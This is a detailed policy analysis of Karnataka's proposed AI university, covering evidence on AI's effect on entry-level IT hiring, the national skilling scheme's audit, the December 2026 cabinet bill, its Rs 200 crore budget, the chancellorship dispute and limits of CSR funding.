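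IISc would also host two proposed semiconductor research centres, one with 80 to 90 machines for making and testing chips. The centres could eventually help with the hardware courses on the committee's list. The plans for them are far more specific than those for the AI Hub, which has no known budget, staff numbers or opening date.

The summit closed with Rs 1,050 crore in investment pledges for deep tech, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bengaluru Tech Summit Ends With Rs 1,050 Cr Deeptech Investment Pledges* (2026). None of these pledges is known to be for the AI university.

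The September plan had also produced no visible results by the end of November. There was no sign of a second committee meeting, a published roadmap or a signed agreement with a company to teach the short courses, or that any course had started or enrolled anyone. Twelve weeks is a short time for a committee to plan a university, but the state had chosen the short courses because they could start immediately, using material that companies already had.

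## Whether AI training leads to jobs in India

Shivakumar wants the AI university to train world-class talent. The state's short courses have no known graduates yet, so the only evidence on jobs comes from the wider market and earlier training schemes. Employers are short of experienced AI specialists, but India's big IT companies are hiring fewer beginners, and job training has usually had small effects.

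### Forecasts of a shortage

In 2025 the consultancy Bain forecast that India could have more than 2.3 million AI job openings by 2027 but only about 1.2 million people to fill them, Deccan Herald reported. The staffing firm TeamLease Digital counted one qualified engineer for every ten open posts in generative AI, Mukherjee reported in Business Standard. In an article carried by Infinity Compliance, Kapil Joshi, an IT staffing executive, said there were six candidates for every ten AI roles and roughly 400,000 "core AI professionals".

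These estimates cannot all describe the same shortage. One candidate for every ten posts is a shortfall of 90% and six for every ten is 40%, while TeamLease's own projection for 2026 was 53%. Bain's estimate of the number of workers is three times Joshi's. Definitions probably explain much of the difference, since Joshi was referring to people who build AI systems, and a broader count could include anyone who uses AI tools in a technical job. A forecast will also show a shortage in almost any year if it defines AI jobs broadly and AI workers narrowly.

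Bain sells advice on adopting AI, and staffing firms earn fees for finding scarce workers, so none of them gains from publishing a low figure, though their figures may still be right. NITI Aayog, the Union government's policy think tank, has argued for a national "India AI Talent Mission" in a report that lists executives from the consultancy BCG and two large IT companies. According to the report, India has over 9 million technology and customer-service workers. Retraining even a tenth of them would be a far bigger task than producing new AI graduates.

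Job advertisements are firmer evidence than forecasts. On the jobs site Indeed, the share of Indian ads that mentioned AI rose from 8.2% to 11.7% in the year to September 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Demand for AI talent surges in India* (2025). This measure is broad, and would include an ad for an accountant who can use a chatbot. The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) counted only ads for jobs that required AI skills, and found that they made up 5.8% of India's white-collar ads. Bengaluru had the highest share of any Indian city.

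Job ads that asked for AI skills offered 28% more pay than other ads for the same occupation and place, while those that asked for general digital skills offered only 12% more. The comparison did not account for experience, so part of the higher pay may reflect years of work, which a course cannot provide.

The shortage is also worst in the skills that take longest to learn. According to the article that quoted Joshi, the biggest gaps are in advanced skills such as adapting large language models and running AI systems reliably once they are in use. Someone who has just finished a 60-hour course cannot do that work. A university could train people for it through master's degrees and doctorates, but this would take years, and the graduates might leave Karnataka. The World Bank notes that the vast majority of South Asia's leading AI researchers emigrate.

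### Hiring by IT companies and GCCs

India's five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees, net of departures, between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Das (2026), in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*, reported that experts doubted steady demand had returned. The rating agency Crisil expects little growth in the sector's headcount this financial year or next, according to Sangeetha's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026).

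Beginners, whom Indian employers call freshers, have fared worse. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reported in October that the biggest IT firms are hiring far fewer new graduates. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of these firms, made 25,000 offers to freshers for the year to March 2027 and said further hiring would depend on demand (Malik, 2026, *TCS made 25,000 fresher offers for FY27; future hiring depends on demand*). Andhrajyothy reported on 5 December that Narayana Murthy saw little chance of mass fresher hiring at present. Murthy co-founded Infosys with Kris Gopalakrishnan, who chairs the AI university's planning committee.

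TCS plans up to 8,900 AI jobs, according to Business Today's *TCS plans up to 8,900 AI jobs as it explores AI acquisitions* (2026). If TCS filled all of them from the two lakh (200,000) people Karnataka wants to train, there would be about 22 trainees for each job.

Reports differ on whether the overall technology job market is growing or shrinking. Openings fell to a 28-month low in June, according to Business Today's *IT hiring falls to 28 month low* (2026), though demand for AI, cloud and cybersecurity skills held up. Two months later, IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) described a report that found demand for tech work up 10% from a year earlier, but fewer entry-level IT roles.

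Much less is known about GCCs, because they are private subsidiaries that do not publish quarterly headcounts. There is no known public count of their entry-level hiring, or of entry-level technology hiring across Bengaluru. This is a serious gap because being near these employers is a large part of the case for putting the university in Bengaluru.

The best available evidence is *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a study of 13 listed Indian IT firms. At the firms whose work overlaps most with what language models can do, annual net hiring fell from 8.3% to 3.1% after 2022. At engineering and research firms, whose work is closer to that of many global capability centres (GCCs), it stayed near 7.7%. The sample is small, and the study's main estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

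GCCs have also tended to recruit people with a few years' experience, often from IT services companies. If those companies train fewer beginners now, GCCs will have fewer experienced people to hire later, a shortage experts warned CNA about. A university that built long work placements into its degrees could supply some of the missing experience.

### What AI does to beginners' jobs

A World Bank report of August 2026 estimated that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in rich ones, according to Business Today (2026). The risk is concentrated in software and business services, where the AI university's graduates would look for work.

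The World Bank's 2025 study is the strongest on India. It drew on a database of 28 million job ads placed in South Asia between 2020 and 2025, the great majority of them Indian. The study scored each occupation for exposure, meaning how far its skills overlap with what generative AI can do. It then compared the number of ads in more and less exposed occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

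Entry-level ads for jobs as exposed to AI as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than ads for jobs as exposed as an electrician's. Ads for senior roles showed no such difference. Among jobs requiring only secondary schooling, ads fell by 24% in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, but there was no such change among jobs requiring a degree. This difference is a reason to favour the university over relying on certificates.

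Job ads are an imperfect measure of hiring, since a company can fill 50 posts from one ad or advertise a post it never fills. Surveying companies avoids that problem but creates others. For *AI and Jobs* (2026), Mishra, Kedia and colleagues surveyed 651 respondents at IT firms in ten Indian cities, including Bengaluru, between November 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI supported the study, which the Delhi think tank ICRIER published.

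| Effect reported by firms | Decrease | No major change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall hiring since adopting AI | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| Entry-level staff over two years | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Mid-level staff over two years | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior staff over two years | 14% | 82% | 4% |

The survey recorded only the direction of change, so a firm that hired three fewer graduates counts the same as one that hired 3,000 fewer. Mishra and colleagues stress that total employment in the sector kept growing, and they found rising demand for software developers, but the World Bank lists software developers among the jobs in which employers cut back. Both findings could be true if firms want more developers with experience and fewer new ones, and both studies found the weakness at entry level.

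In the same survey, 63% of firms said AI had shifted their hiring towards people who combine AI skills with knowledge of a field such as banking or health care. A short AI course could therefore do more for a working nurse or accountant than for a new computing graduate. The survey also found that 68% of firms retrained their staff through in-house programmes, while 32% used outside partners, so many employers may not look to the Karnataka government for this training.

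Mishra and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold if AI use expands dramatically. AI systems have improved a great deal since the survey ended in January. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) report that the length of tasks leading models can complete with 50% success has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that pace, task length would have grown roughly tenfold between January and December.

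The most detailed data on young workers come from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

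Employment of young people fell mostly because employers stopped hiring them, rather than because they dismissed them. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it to help with their own work. The pattern remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computing jobs. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused all of the pattern. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

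### Other explanations for weak hiring

Interest rates could explain part of the fall. Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed American occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and then closely followed the central bank's interest rate. Once they allowed for interest rates, the release of ChatGPT explained almost nothing more. In a separate analysis of 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles, they found that people who graduated from 2021 onwards were entering exposed jobs at lower rates before ChatGPT came out.

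This is good evidence that AI did not cause the whole slump, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. Unemployment records cover people who lost a job and claimed benefits, so they leave out most new graduates who never got a first job. The LinkedIn data on first jobs stop in December 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers widened from 15% to 19% between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Higher interest rates may have started the decline, and AI may have prolonged it.

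Remote work is another possible cause of the fall in entry-level hiring, because beginners are harder to train from a distance. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes research on job ads and new hires in four English-speaking countries in which remote work explained the fall better than AI did. But jobs that people can do from home are mostly jobs that AI can help with (the correlation was 0.7), so the data can't easily separate their effects. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites studies that found a fall in junior hiring in the United States and Sweden, and others that found no distinct fall after language models appeared.

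If high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom caused the fall in junior jobs, those jobs will return and people who train now will be ready for them. If companies now use AI for the work they used to give beginners, a certificate in AI will not bring those jobs back. The Indian studies suggest that AI is at least part of the cause, so it is risky for Karnataka to plan for a full recovery.

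Frank and colleagues also report the most encouraging result for a university. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the tasks that language models can do found work sooner, and they earned more in their first job if they entered a highly exposed occupation. The course outlines date from 2017 or earlier, so they describe ordinary teaching in subjects such as programming, not training in AI tools. The result supports degrees with a solid technical base but provides little evidence about short courses.

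American students seem less confident about computing degrees. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from universities, released the data on 29 October. Students may be reacting to headlines as much as to the job market, and Indian students have fewer well-paid alternatives to IT. But Karnataka should not assume that applicants will fill a large new campus. Enrolling while others stay away could still make sense, because today's entrants will graduate around 2030 and may face less competition then.

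### The audit of the national skilling scheme

India has already tried short job training on a large scale. In July 2015, the Union government launched its main skilling scheme, the Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), whose first three phases aimed to train and certify about 1.32 crore (13.2 million) people. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, reported on these phases in December 2025. Of the 56 lakh (5.6 million) people certified through the scheme's short courses and special projects, 41% were placed in jobs, according to PRS Legislative Research's *CAG Report Summary*.

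That percentage leaves out everyone who enrolled but dropped out or failed, so the share of all trainees who found work was lower. Under the guidelines for the scheme's second phase, training centres reported their own placements within about three months of certification, and part of their fee depended on placements. Self-employment could count as a placement, and a job that ended in the fourth month would still count.

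The auditor could not easily check the claims. The Wire reported that the records had no usable bank account details for 94.53% of beneficiaries and contained duplicate photographs and invalid or repeated phone numbers. Moneylife's *94% Bank Details Missing, Underage Candidates Certified, Placements Unverifiable* (2026) adds that the scheme did little to verify job outcomes.

The Wire also reported that the national scheme had no objective assessment of which jobs employers needed to fill. Karnataka could repeat this mistake if it starts from the courses that companies offer. It has some advantages over the national scheme, because many of its trainees would be college students whom the state can trace, and its planning committee has at least discussed measuring jobs. But the 70% placement target of its existing scheme, Nipuna Karnataka, is far above any placement rate the national scheme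 achieved.

### How many of two lakh trainees would owe their job to a course

Even an accurate placement rate overstates a course's effect, because some trainees would have found work anyway. Suppose 41 of every 100 trainees have a job six months after a course, and so do 38 of every 100 similar people who did not take it. The placement rate is 41%, but the course has put only three more people in every 100 into work.

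To measure the effect of training on employment, researchers run randomised trials in which they offer places by lottery and compare the winners with the losers, who are alike on average except for the offer. In a 2017 review of such trials in developing countries, the World Bank economist David McKenzie found that vocational training raised employment by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The World Bank's South Asia report cites his review and describes the evidence on retraining as mixed.

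Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani (2017) found a larger effect in a trial of a six-month tailoring course for women in poor parts of New Delhi. Women offered a place were 6 percentage points more likely to be employed than the control group, and the gain lasted at least 18 months.

The table applies these results, and the two placement rates, to two lakh people.

| Measure | Rate | People out of two lakh |
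|---|---|---|
| Nipuna Karnataka's placement target | 70% | 140,000 |
| Placement rate in the national scheme | 41% | 82,000 |
| Extra people in work, high effect (Delhi trial) | 6 points | 12,000 |
| Extra people in work, low effect (McKenzie's average) | 2.3 points | 4,600 |

If Karnataka matched the national placement rate, it could announce 82,000 jobs. About 15% of the people in those jobs would have found work because of the course under the high effect, and fewer than 6% under the low effect. At an assumed cost of Rs 10,000 per trainee, the programme would cost Rs 200 crore (2 billion rupees), or between Rs 1.7 lakh and Rs 4.3 lakh for each extra person in work.

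Both effects are averages over everyone offered a place, including those who never finished, so the effect on people who completed a course would be larger. But a 60-hour AI course is much shorter than six months of tailoring, and a tailor can start earning at home with a sewing machine. Many engineering students would find some kind of job without the course, which limits how much it can raise their employment, though it might help them get a better job. In Delhi, the women's average earnings rose by much more than their employment did, though from a very low base.

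Trainees may also take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. If a company has 100 junior posts and fills ten of them with certificate holders, ten other applicants miss out and total employment in Karnataka is unchanged. Comparing trainees with non-trainees would still make the training look successful. Such displacement is most likely when junior posts are scarce, as they are now.

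### The comparison group Karnataka would need

Karnataka could measure the effect of its own courses at modest cost by comparing people who took them with applicants who met the entry requirements but did not get a place. This would be fairer than a comparison with people who never applied, because those who sign up for an AI course are probably more ambitious and better informed than those who don't. Where a course has more qualified applicants than seats, the state could choose students by lottery, which is also a defensible way to share out a public benefit.

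The state would then need to track work and pay in both groups for about 18 months, including people who dropped out of the course. The training companies should not collect the data, since they have a stake in the results. India's provident fund, a compulsory retirement scheme for employees of larger firms, holds monthly records that could confirm many formal jobs, but the state would need a survey to cover the self-employed.

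Detecting a small effect requires large groups. If about half the people in the comparison group find work, detecting a gain of 6 percentage points requires roughly 1,100 people in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a gain of 2.3 points requires about 7,400 in each, which is less than 4% of two lakh.

A lottery that denies people training may be hard to defend politically. The state could instead give every qualified applicant a place and draw lots to decide who starts first, using those still waiting as the comparison group. This would measure the effect of training over only six months or a year, because the comparison ends once the second group begins its course. Under either design, the state would have to draw lots before the first large intake, since it can't create a fair comparison group afterwards.

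## December 2026: the university bill and its funding

The Karnataka cabinet approved a bill to create the AI university on Wednesday 2 December 2026. It met in Belagavi, where the state legislature was holding its winter session, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka Cabinet clears repeal of anti-conversion law*. That night the Hindi-language news site Prabhasakshi (2026) put the university's budget at Rs 200 crore (2 billion rupees), the first known figure for the project.

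The university was one of the less contentious items on the agenda. The cabinet also agreed to repeal the previous BJP government's law on religious conversion, and asked for legal advice before deciding whether to repeal that government's law on cattle slaughter. It approved a bill to punish insults to Kannada culture and the state anthem, and decided to ask the Union government again to allow a state flag. Before the meeting, Priyank Kharge, the home and IT minister, defended the repeal of the conversion law as a manifesto promise. No minister is known to have commented on the university that day.

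### Where the bill stood on 5 December

There was no public sign by 5 December that the government had introduced the bill in either house. It still had a good chance to do so, since the houses were sitting and Madhyamam had reported in August that the draft would come to this session. But the conversion law and the Kannada bill were likely to take up much of the debating time.

If the session ends first, the government can wait for the next one, which is usually held early in the year. It could also ask the governor for an ordinance, as Kerala's government did for its digital university in 2020. An ordinance lapses six weeks after the legislature meets again unless the houses replace it with an Act, so a university founded that way would begin with an uncertain legal status. The project will take years, so a delay of a few months would matter mainly because the next state election is due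 by May 2028.

The bill's text and formal title do not appear to be public either, as a state legislature generally publishes a bill when a minister introduces it. Until then, the best guide to its contents is officials' statements and news reports about the plan since July.

| Subject | Latest known information | Month |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The state will build the university in phases | December |
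| Budget | Rs 200 crore | December |
| Sources of money | Government, industry partnerships, CSR, philanthropy and research sponsorship | December |
| Degrees | Degree teaching and routes to a PhD, with possible joint programmes | September |
| Campuses | 100 acres in Bengaluru and five regional campuses | July |
| Chancellor, vice-chancellor and governing board | None | |
| Admissions, reserved places and fees | None | |

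The bill may differ from the July and September plans. The regional campuses are most likely to change, because splitting Rs 200 crore equally among six campuses would give each about Rs 33 crore. If it builds in phases, the government can easily keep all six in the plan while paying for one.

Whether the government amends the general law on state universities or passes a separate Act will matter as much as any single clause in the bill. In 2022 the BJP government created the district universities by amending the general law, so they came under the same rules as the older ones. A separate Act could give the AI university its own governing bodies, pay scales and hiring rules. The state has used separate Acts for specialised institutions before. In December 2021 the government introduced separate bills for a university of traditional medicine and for University Visvesvaraya College of Engineering,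 according to Udayavani's *Three bills including two university bills introduced in Karnataka assembly* (2021).

Some admissions rules would apply whatever the bill provides. A state public university has to reserve places for Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and backward classes. A campus at Kalaburagi would also come under Article 371J of the Constitution, which lets the state reserve places for people from its poorer north-eastern districts. Under a 2013 order, colleges there keep 70% of their seats for local students. Fees are less settled, and they matter more to the students who would most need a public university.

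### What Rs 200 crore would pay for

Rs 200 crore is a hundred times the annual funding planned for each district university. But it is less than three-fifths of the Rs 342 crore the Higher Education Council thought an ordinary new university needed, and little more than a quarter of the proposed cost of the Amaravati campus. In September the same cabinet approved Rs 249 crore to upgrade one engineering college.

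These comparisons depend on what the figure covers, which Prabhasakshi did not specify in its summary of the decision. It could be a building grant, the cost of the first phase or several years' total spending, and it may include gifts the state hopes to raise from companies. If the state pays all of it over five years, the university would receive Rs 40 crore a year, a large sum for a small institution. The state would pay only Rs 20 crore a year if it expects donors to supply half.

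Suppose that a permanent AI teacher costs the university an average of Rs 30 lakh (3 million rupees) a year, well above a new assistant professor's pay but far below what a multinational would offer a senior engineer. At the usual Indian ratio, 900 students would need 45 teachers, who would cost Rs 13.5 crore a year. Employing 140 teachers, as MBZUAI does, would cost Rs 42 crore, more than the whole Rs 40 crore even before spending on computers, buildings or scholarships.

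The two bills of December 2021 suggest that a sum announced with a bill is a weak guide to what the government will spend and when. The government said the university of traditional medicine at Shivamogga would cost about Rs 20 crore, but added that it would use an existing college's facilities and so need no extra spending at that stage. The engineering college did not get most of its money until September 2026.

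The bill's financial memorandum should give an official cost. The next state budget, normally presented in February or March, should show how much the government is ready to pay in the first full year.

### The governor or the chief minister as chancellor

The governor is chancellor of most of Karnataka's public universities. Under the general universities law, the state government sends the chancellor a panel of names, and the chancellor appoints one of them as vice-chancellor with "the concurrence of the State Government" (extracts in PRS Legislative Research, 2025). The governor and the government can therefore each block an appointment. When they are political rivals, a university can go without a permanent vice-chancellor while they disagree.

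Siddaramaiah's cabinet tried to change this for one university. On 28 November 2024 it approved a bill that would give the chief minister all the chancellor's powers at the Karnataka State Rural Development and Panchayat Raj University, which specialises in village government. HK Patil, the law minister, said that "with this amendment, the Chief Minister will be the Chancellor", according to NDTV's *Karnataka replaces governor with chief minister as university chancellor*.

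The Week connected the bill with a personal quarrel between Governor Gehlot and Siddaramaiah. Gehlot had recently allowed Siddaramaiah's prosecution over the allotment of land in Mysuru, and the cabinet had since grown keener to reduce the governor's powers.

Its supporters have a sound constitutional argument, because a governor is chancellor only under state law, and a legislature that can create the post can give it to someone else. The state government also pays for the universities and answers to voters for them, whereas the Union government chooses the governor. In 2010 a national commission on centre-state relations, led by the former chief justice M M Punchhi, advised against making governors chancellors.

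However, if the chief minister is also chancellor, two separate offices no longer have to agree on a candidate. If the general law's procedure stayed the same, one government would send the list, choose from it and concur with its own choice. Governors can favour their own side too, but when two politically opposed offices must agree, each has some reason to accept a candidate with academic standing.

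Other states have also fought over who should be chancellor. In June 2022 West Bengal's assembly voted to make the chief minister chancellor of 31 state universities (Roy, 2022, *Why governors and state govts don’t see eye to eye*). That December, Kerala's assembly voted to appoint distinguished academics as chancellors instead. Neither change became law, because the governors reserved both bills for the president of India, who withheld assent from Kerala's in 2024 and West Bengal's in 2025.

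Nobody has publicly said whom Karnataka's AI university bill names as chancellor. If it names the chief minister, Governor Gehlot could reserve the bill for the president, and the university could wait years for a decision. Shivakumar therefore has a practical reason to name the governor instead, at least at first.

The AI bill could let the state government appoint the university's first vice-chancellor. The general law contains an exception under which the government appointed the first vice-chancellors of two universities, Vijayanagara Sri Krishnadevaraya and Ranichannamma. Because a first vice-chancellor does so much to shape a new university, a similar clause in the AI bill would, for some years, give the government more influence than the chancellorship would.

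### The five sources of money

Hindustan Times lists five sources of money for the university but not the share each would contribute. Each source suits only some costs, so the list alone doesn't show that all of the university's costs would be covered.

Government support is the only funding source that can be expected to pay for permanent staff year after year. In an industry partnership, a company might contract to lend engineers, equip a laboratory or provide computing power in return for access to students and research. Research sponsorship pays for a particular project, usually including the researchers hired for it, and ends with the project. A university normally needs researchers before it can attract sponsors, so sponsorship will bring in little at the start.

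Gifts from individuals and foundations are more flexible. A donor can give an endowment, which the university invests so that the returns fund something permanently. If an endowment can safely pay out 4% a year, a post that costs Rs 30 lakh a year needs Rs 7.5 crore. Endowing 45 posts would take almost Rs 340 crore, more than the university's whole reported budget. Bengaluru has people rich enough to give that much, and Kris Gopalakrishnan, who chairs the planning committee, knows many of them. Still, it is hard to persuade donors to endow a university with no track record.

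CSR money is the source that companies have least choice about, since the law makes them spend it on something.

### How the CSR rule works

Section 135 of the Companies Act 2013 covers any company that had a net worth of at least Rs 500 crore, a turnover of at least Rs 1,000 crore or a net profit of at least Rs 5 crore in the previous financial year. The company must spend at least 2% of its average net profit before tax over the previous three years on purposes listed in the Act's Schedule VII. It must move any unspent money to a government fund or, for a project already under way, to a special account.

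Gifts to a university can qualify under Schedule VII in two ways. The schedule lists the promotion of education, which is broad enough to cover classrooms and scholarships. It also lists contributions to publicly funded universities that do research in science, technology, engineering or medicine aimed at the United Nations' development goals. A state public university for AI should fit both descriptions once it has researchers. Until the bill becomes law, there is no university to receive gifts, so companies would have to give through another eligible body, such as a registered trust or a society founded by the state.

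A company whose profits have averaged Rs 1,000 crore (10 billion rupees) must spend Rs 20 crore a year on CSR, or Rs 100 crore over five years if its profits stay the same. The table shows how many such companies would be needed to match three sums over five years, rounded up.

| Sum to match | Amount | Companies giving all their CSR money | Companies giving a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported budget of the AI university | Rs 200 crore | 2 | 20 |
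| Higher Education Council's estimate for one new university | Rs 342 crore | 4 | 35 |
| Proposed cost of the Amaravati campus | Rs 730.70 crore | 8 | 74 |

The last column is more realistic. Large companies already support schools, hospitals and water projects, often through their own foundations, and few would drop these for a university. Even a tenth, Rs 2 crore a year for five years, is a generous gift to an institution that has not opened. The Amaravati figure is the closest in subject but includes costly clean rooms for chips and quantum devices. The council's estimate is for a general university, without the computing power that AI research needs. A full AI campus would probably cost an amount between these two estimates.

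Global capability centres would donate less than their parent companies' size suggests. The parent typically pays a centre its costs plus a fixed margin, so the centre's profits in India are modest. A centre that costs Rs 500 crore a year to run and earns a 15% margin makes a profit of Rs 75 crore, and its CSR obligation is Rs 1.5 crore. If it gave a tenth of that to the university, the Rs 15 lakh would pay for a few scholarships.

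The rules also prevent companies from using CSR money for two of the university's greatest needs, an endowment and long-term support for professors. In guidance issued in 2021, the Union corporate affairs ministry ruled out contributions to any body's corpus, the permanent fund from which an endowment pays. CSR projects can run for no more than three years after the financial year in which they start, so this money cannot support a professor for a career. Under the same guidance, companies cannot count the monetary value of gifts in kind towards the 2%. Lending the university engineers or giving it free computing time may be more useful than writing a cheque, but the company would still owe its full CSR spending.

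CSR money is best suited to buildings, equipment and scholarships. The rules allow a public authority, which would include a state university, to own a building or laboratory paid for with CSR money. Such gifts also create costs. A Rs 20 crore laboratory would be worth much less than that to a university with no budget for electricity, technicians and the replacement of computers that may be out of date in four or five years.

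### Whether company money would steer the university

Companies have been involved in the plan since early July, when Shivakumar asked them and others for suggestions. "Whatever the world needs, we want to provide it from Bengaluru," he told reporters then, according to Careers360.

The argument against this closeness is that a public university should also do work no company will pay for. A health worker in Raichur might need a tool that understands spoken Kannada and runs on a cheap phone. Citizens might need someone to test whether facial recognition in schools works equally well on all children. Such tests could embarrass the government and the supplier, and if the supplier has paid for the laboratory, a researcher has a reason to choose another topic.

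A donor seldom has to give orders to have this effect. Medicine has the best evidence, because researchers can compare thousands of similar trials. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices reached favourable results and conclusions more often than other studies did. AI research differs from drug trials in many ways, but a university testing a sponsor's model would be in much the same position as researchers testing a sponsor's drug.

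Companies could also influence teaching, probably more so in the early years. A new university short of staff will be tempted to use a company's ready-made course, taught by the company's engineers with its software. The planned short courses already risk training people on one firm's products, and that risk is more serious in a degree because it takes three or four years.

Supporters of company involvement can reply that a university that kept its distance from companies might be independent but unable to teach AI properly. Karnataka's public universities are short of permanent teachers, and the state has shown little willingness to pay for them. Companies employ most of the people who know how to build current AI systems and own nearly all the computers that can train them. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that about 70% of new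 AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

Companies also have jobs to offer, and an employer that helped design a degree is more likely to give its students long placements, which would provide the experience that entry-level applicants now lack. State control is hardly neutral, since ministers have their own interest in flattering results. An employer on the board might object to an unqualified vice-chancellor sooner than an official would.

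This reply gives strong reasons for the university to work with companies, but much weaker ones for letting them help govern it. A company can lend teachers, provide computing power and recruit graduates under a contract, without a vote on the budget. Still, seats for industry are common. A bill in Goa would put industry experts on both a public university's governing body and its executive council, alongside academics, state representatives and retired judges, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Goa Public Universities Bill 2025*. The governing body would review broad policy, accounts and audit reports, and the executive council would be the main decision-making body.

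The influence a seat gives depends on which body it is on and who chooses the member. A donor's serving executive on a small committee that approves courses or appoints professors could threaten research, while a retired engineer picked by the state for one of 15 seats on a supervisory board does not. Karnataka's bill could bar companies from choosing their own representatives, make members withdraw from decisions about their employers, and leave syllabuses and examinations to academics. It could also require the university to publish its gifts and contracts, and protect its researchers' right to publish results that a sponsor dislikes.

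The number of donors also matters. If 20 companies each gave Rs 2 crore a year, the university could afford to lose any one of them. If one company gave Rs 20 crore a year, it would supply half of a Rs 40 crore annual budget, and a vice-chancellor would hesitate to offend it even if it had no seat on any of the university's governing bodies. The best protection is a state grant large enough to pay the permanent staff, because the university could then turn down a bad contract without losing the money for salaries.
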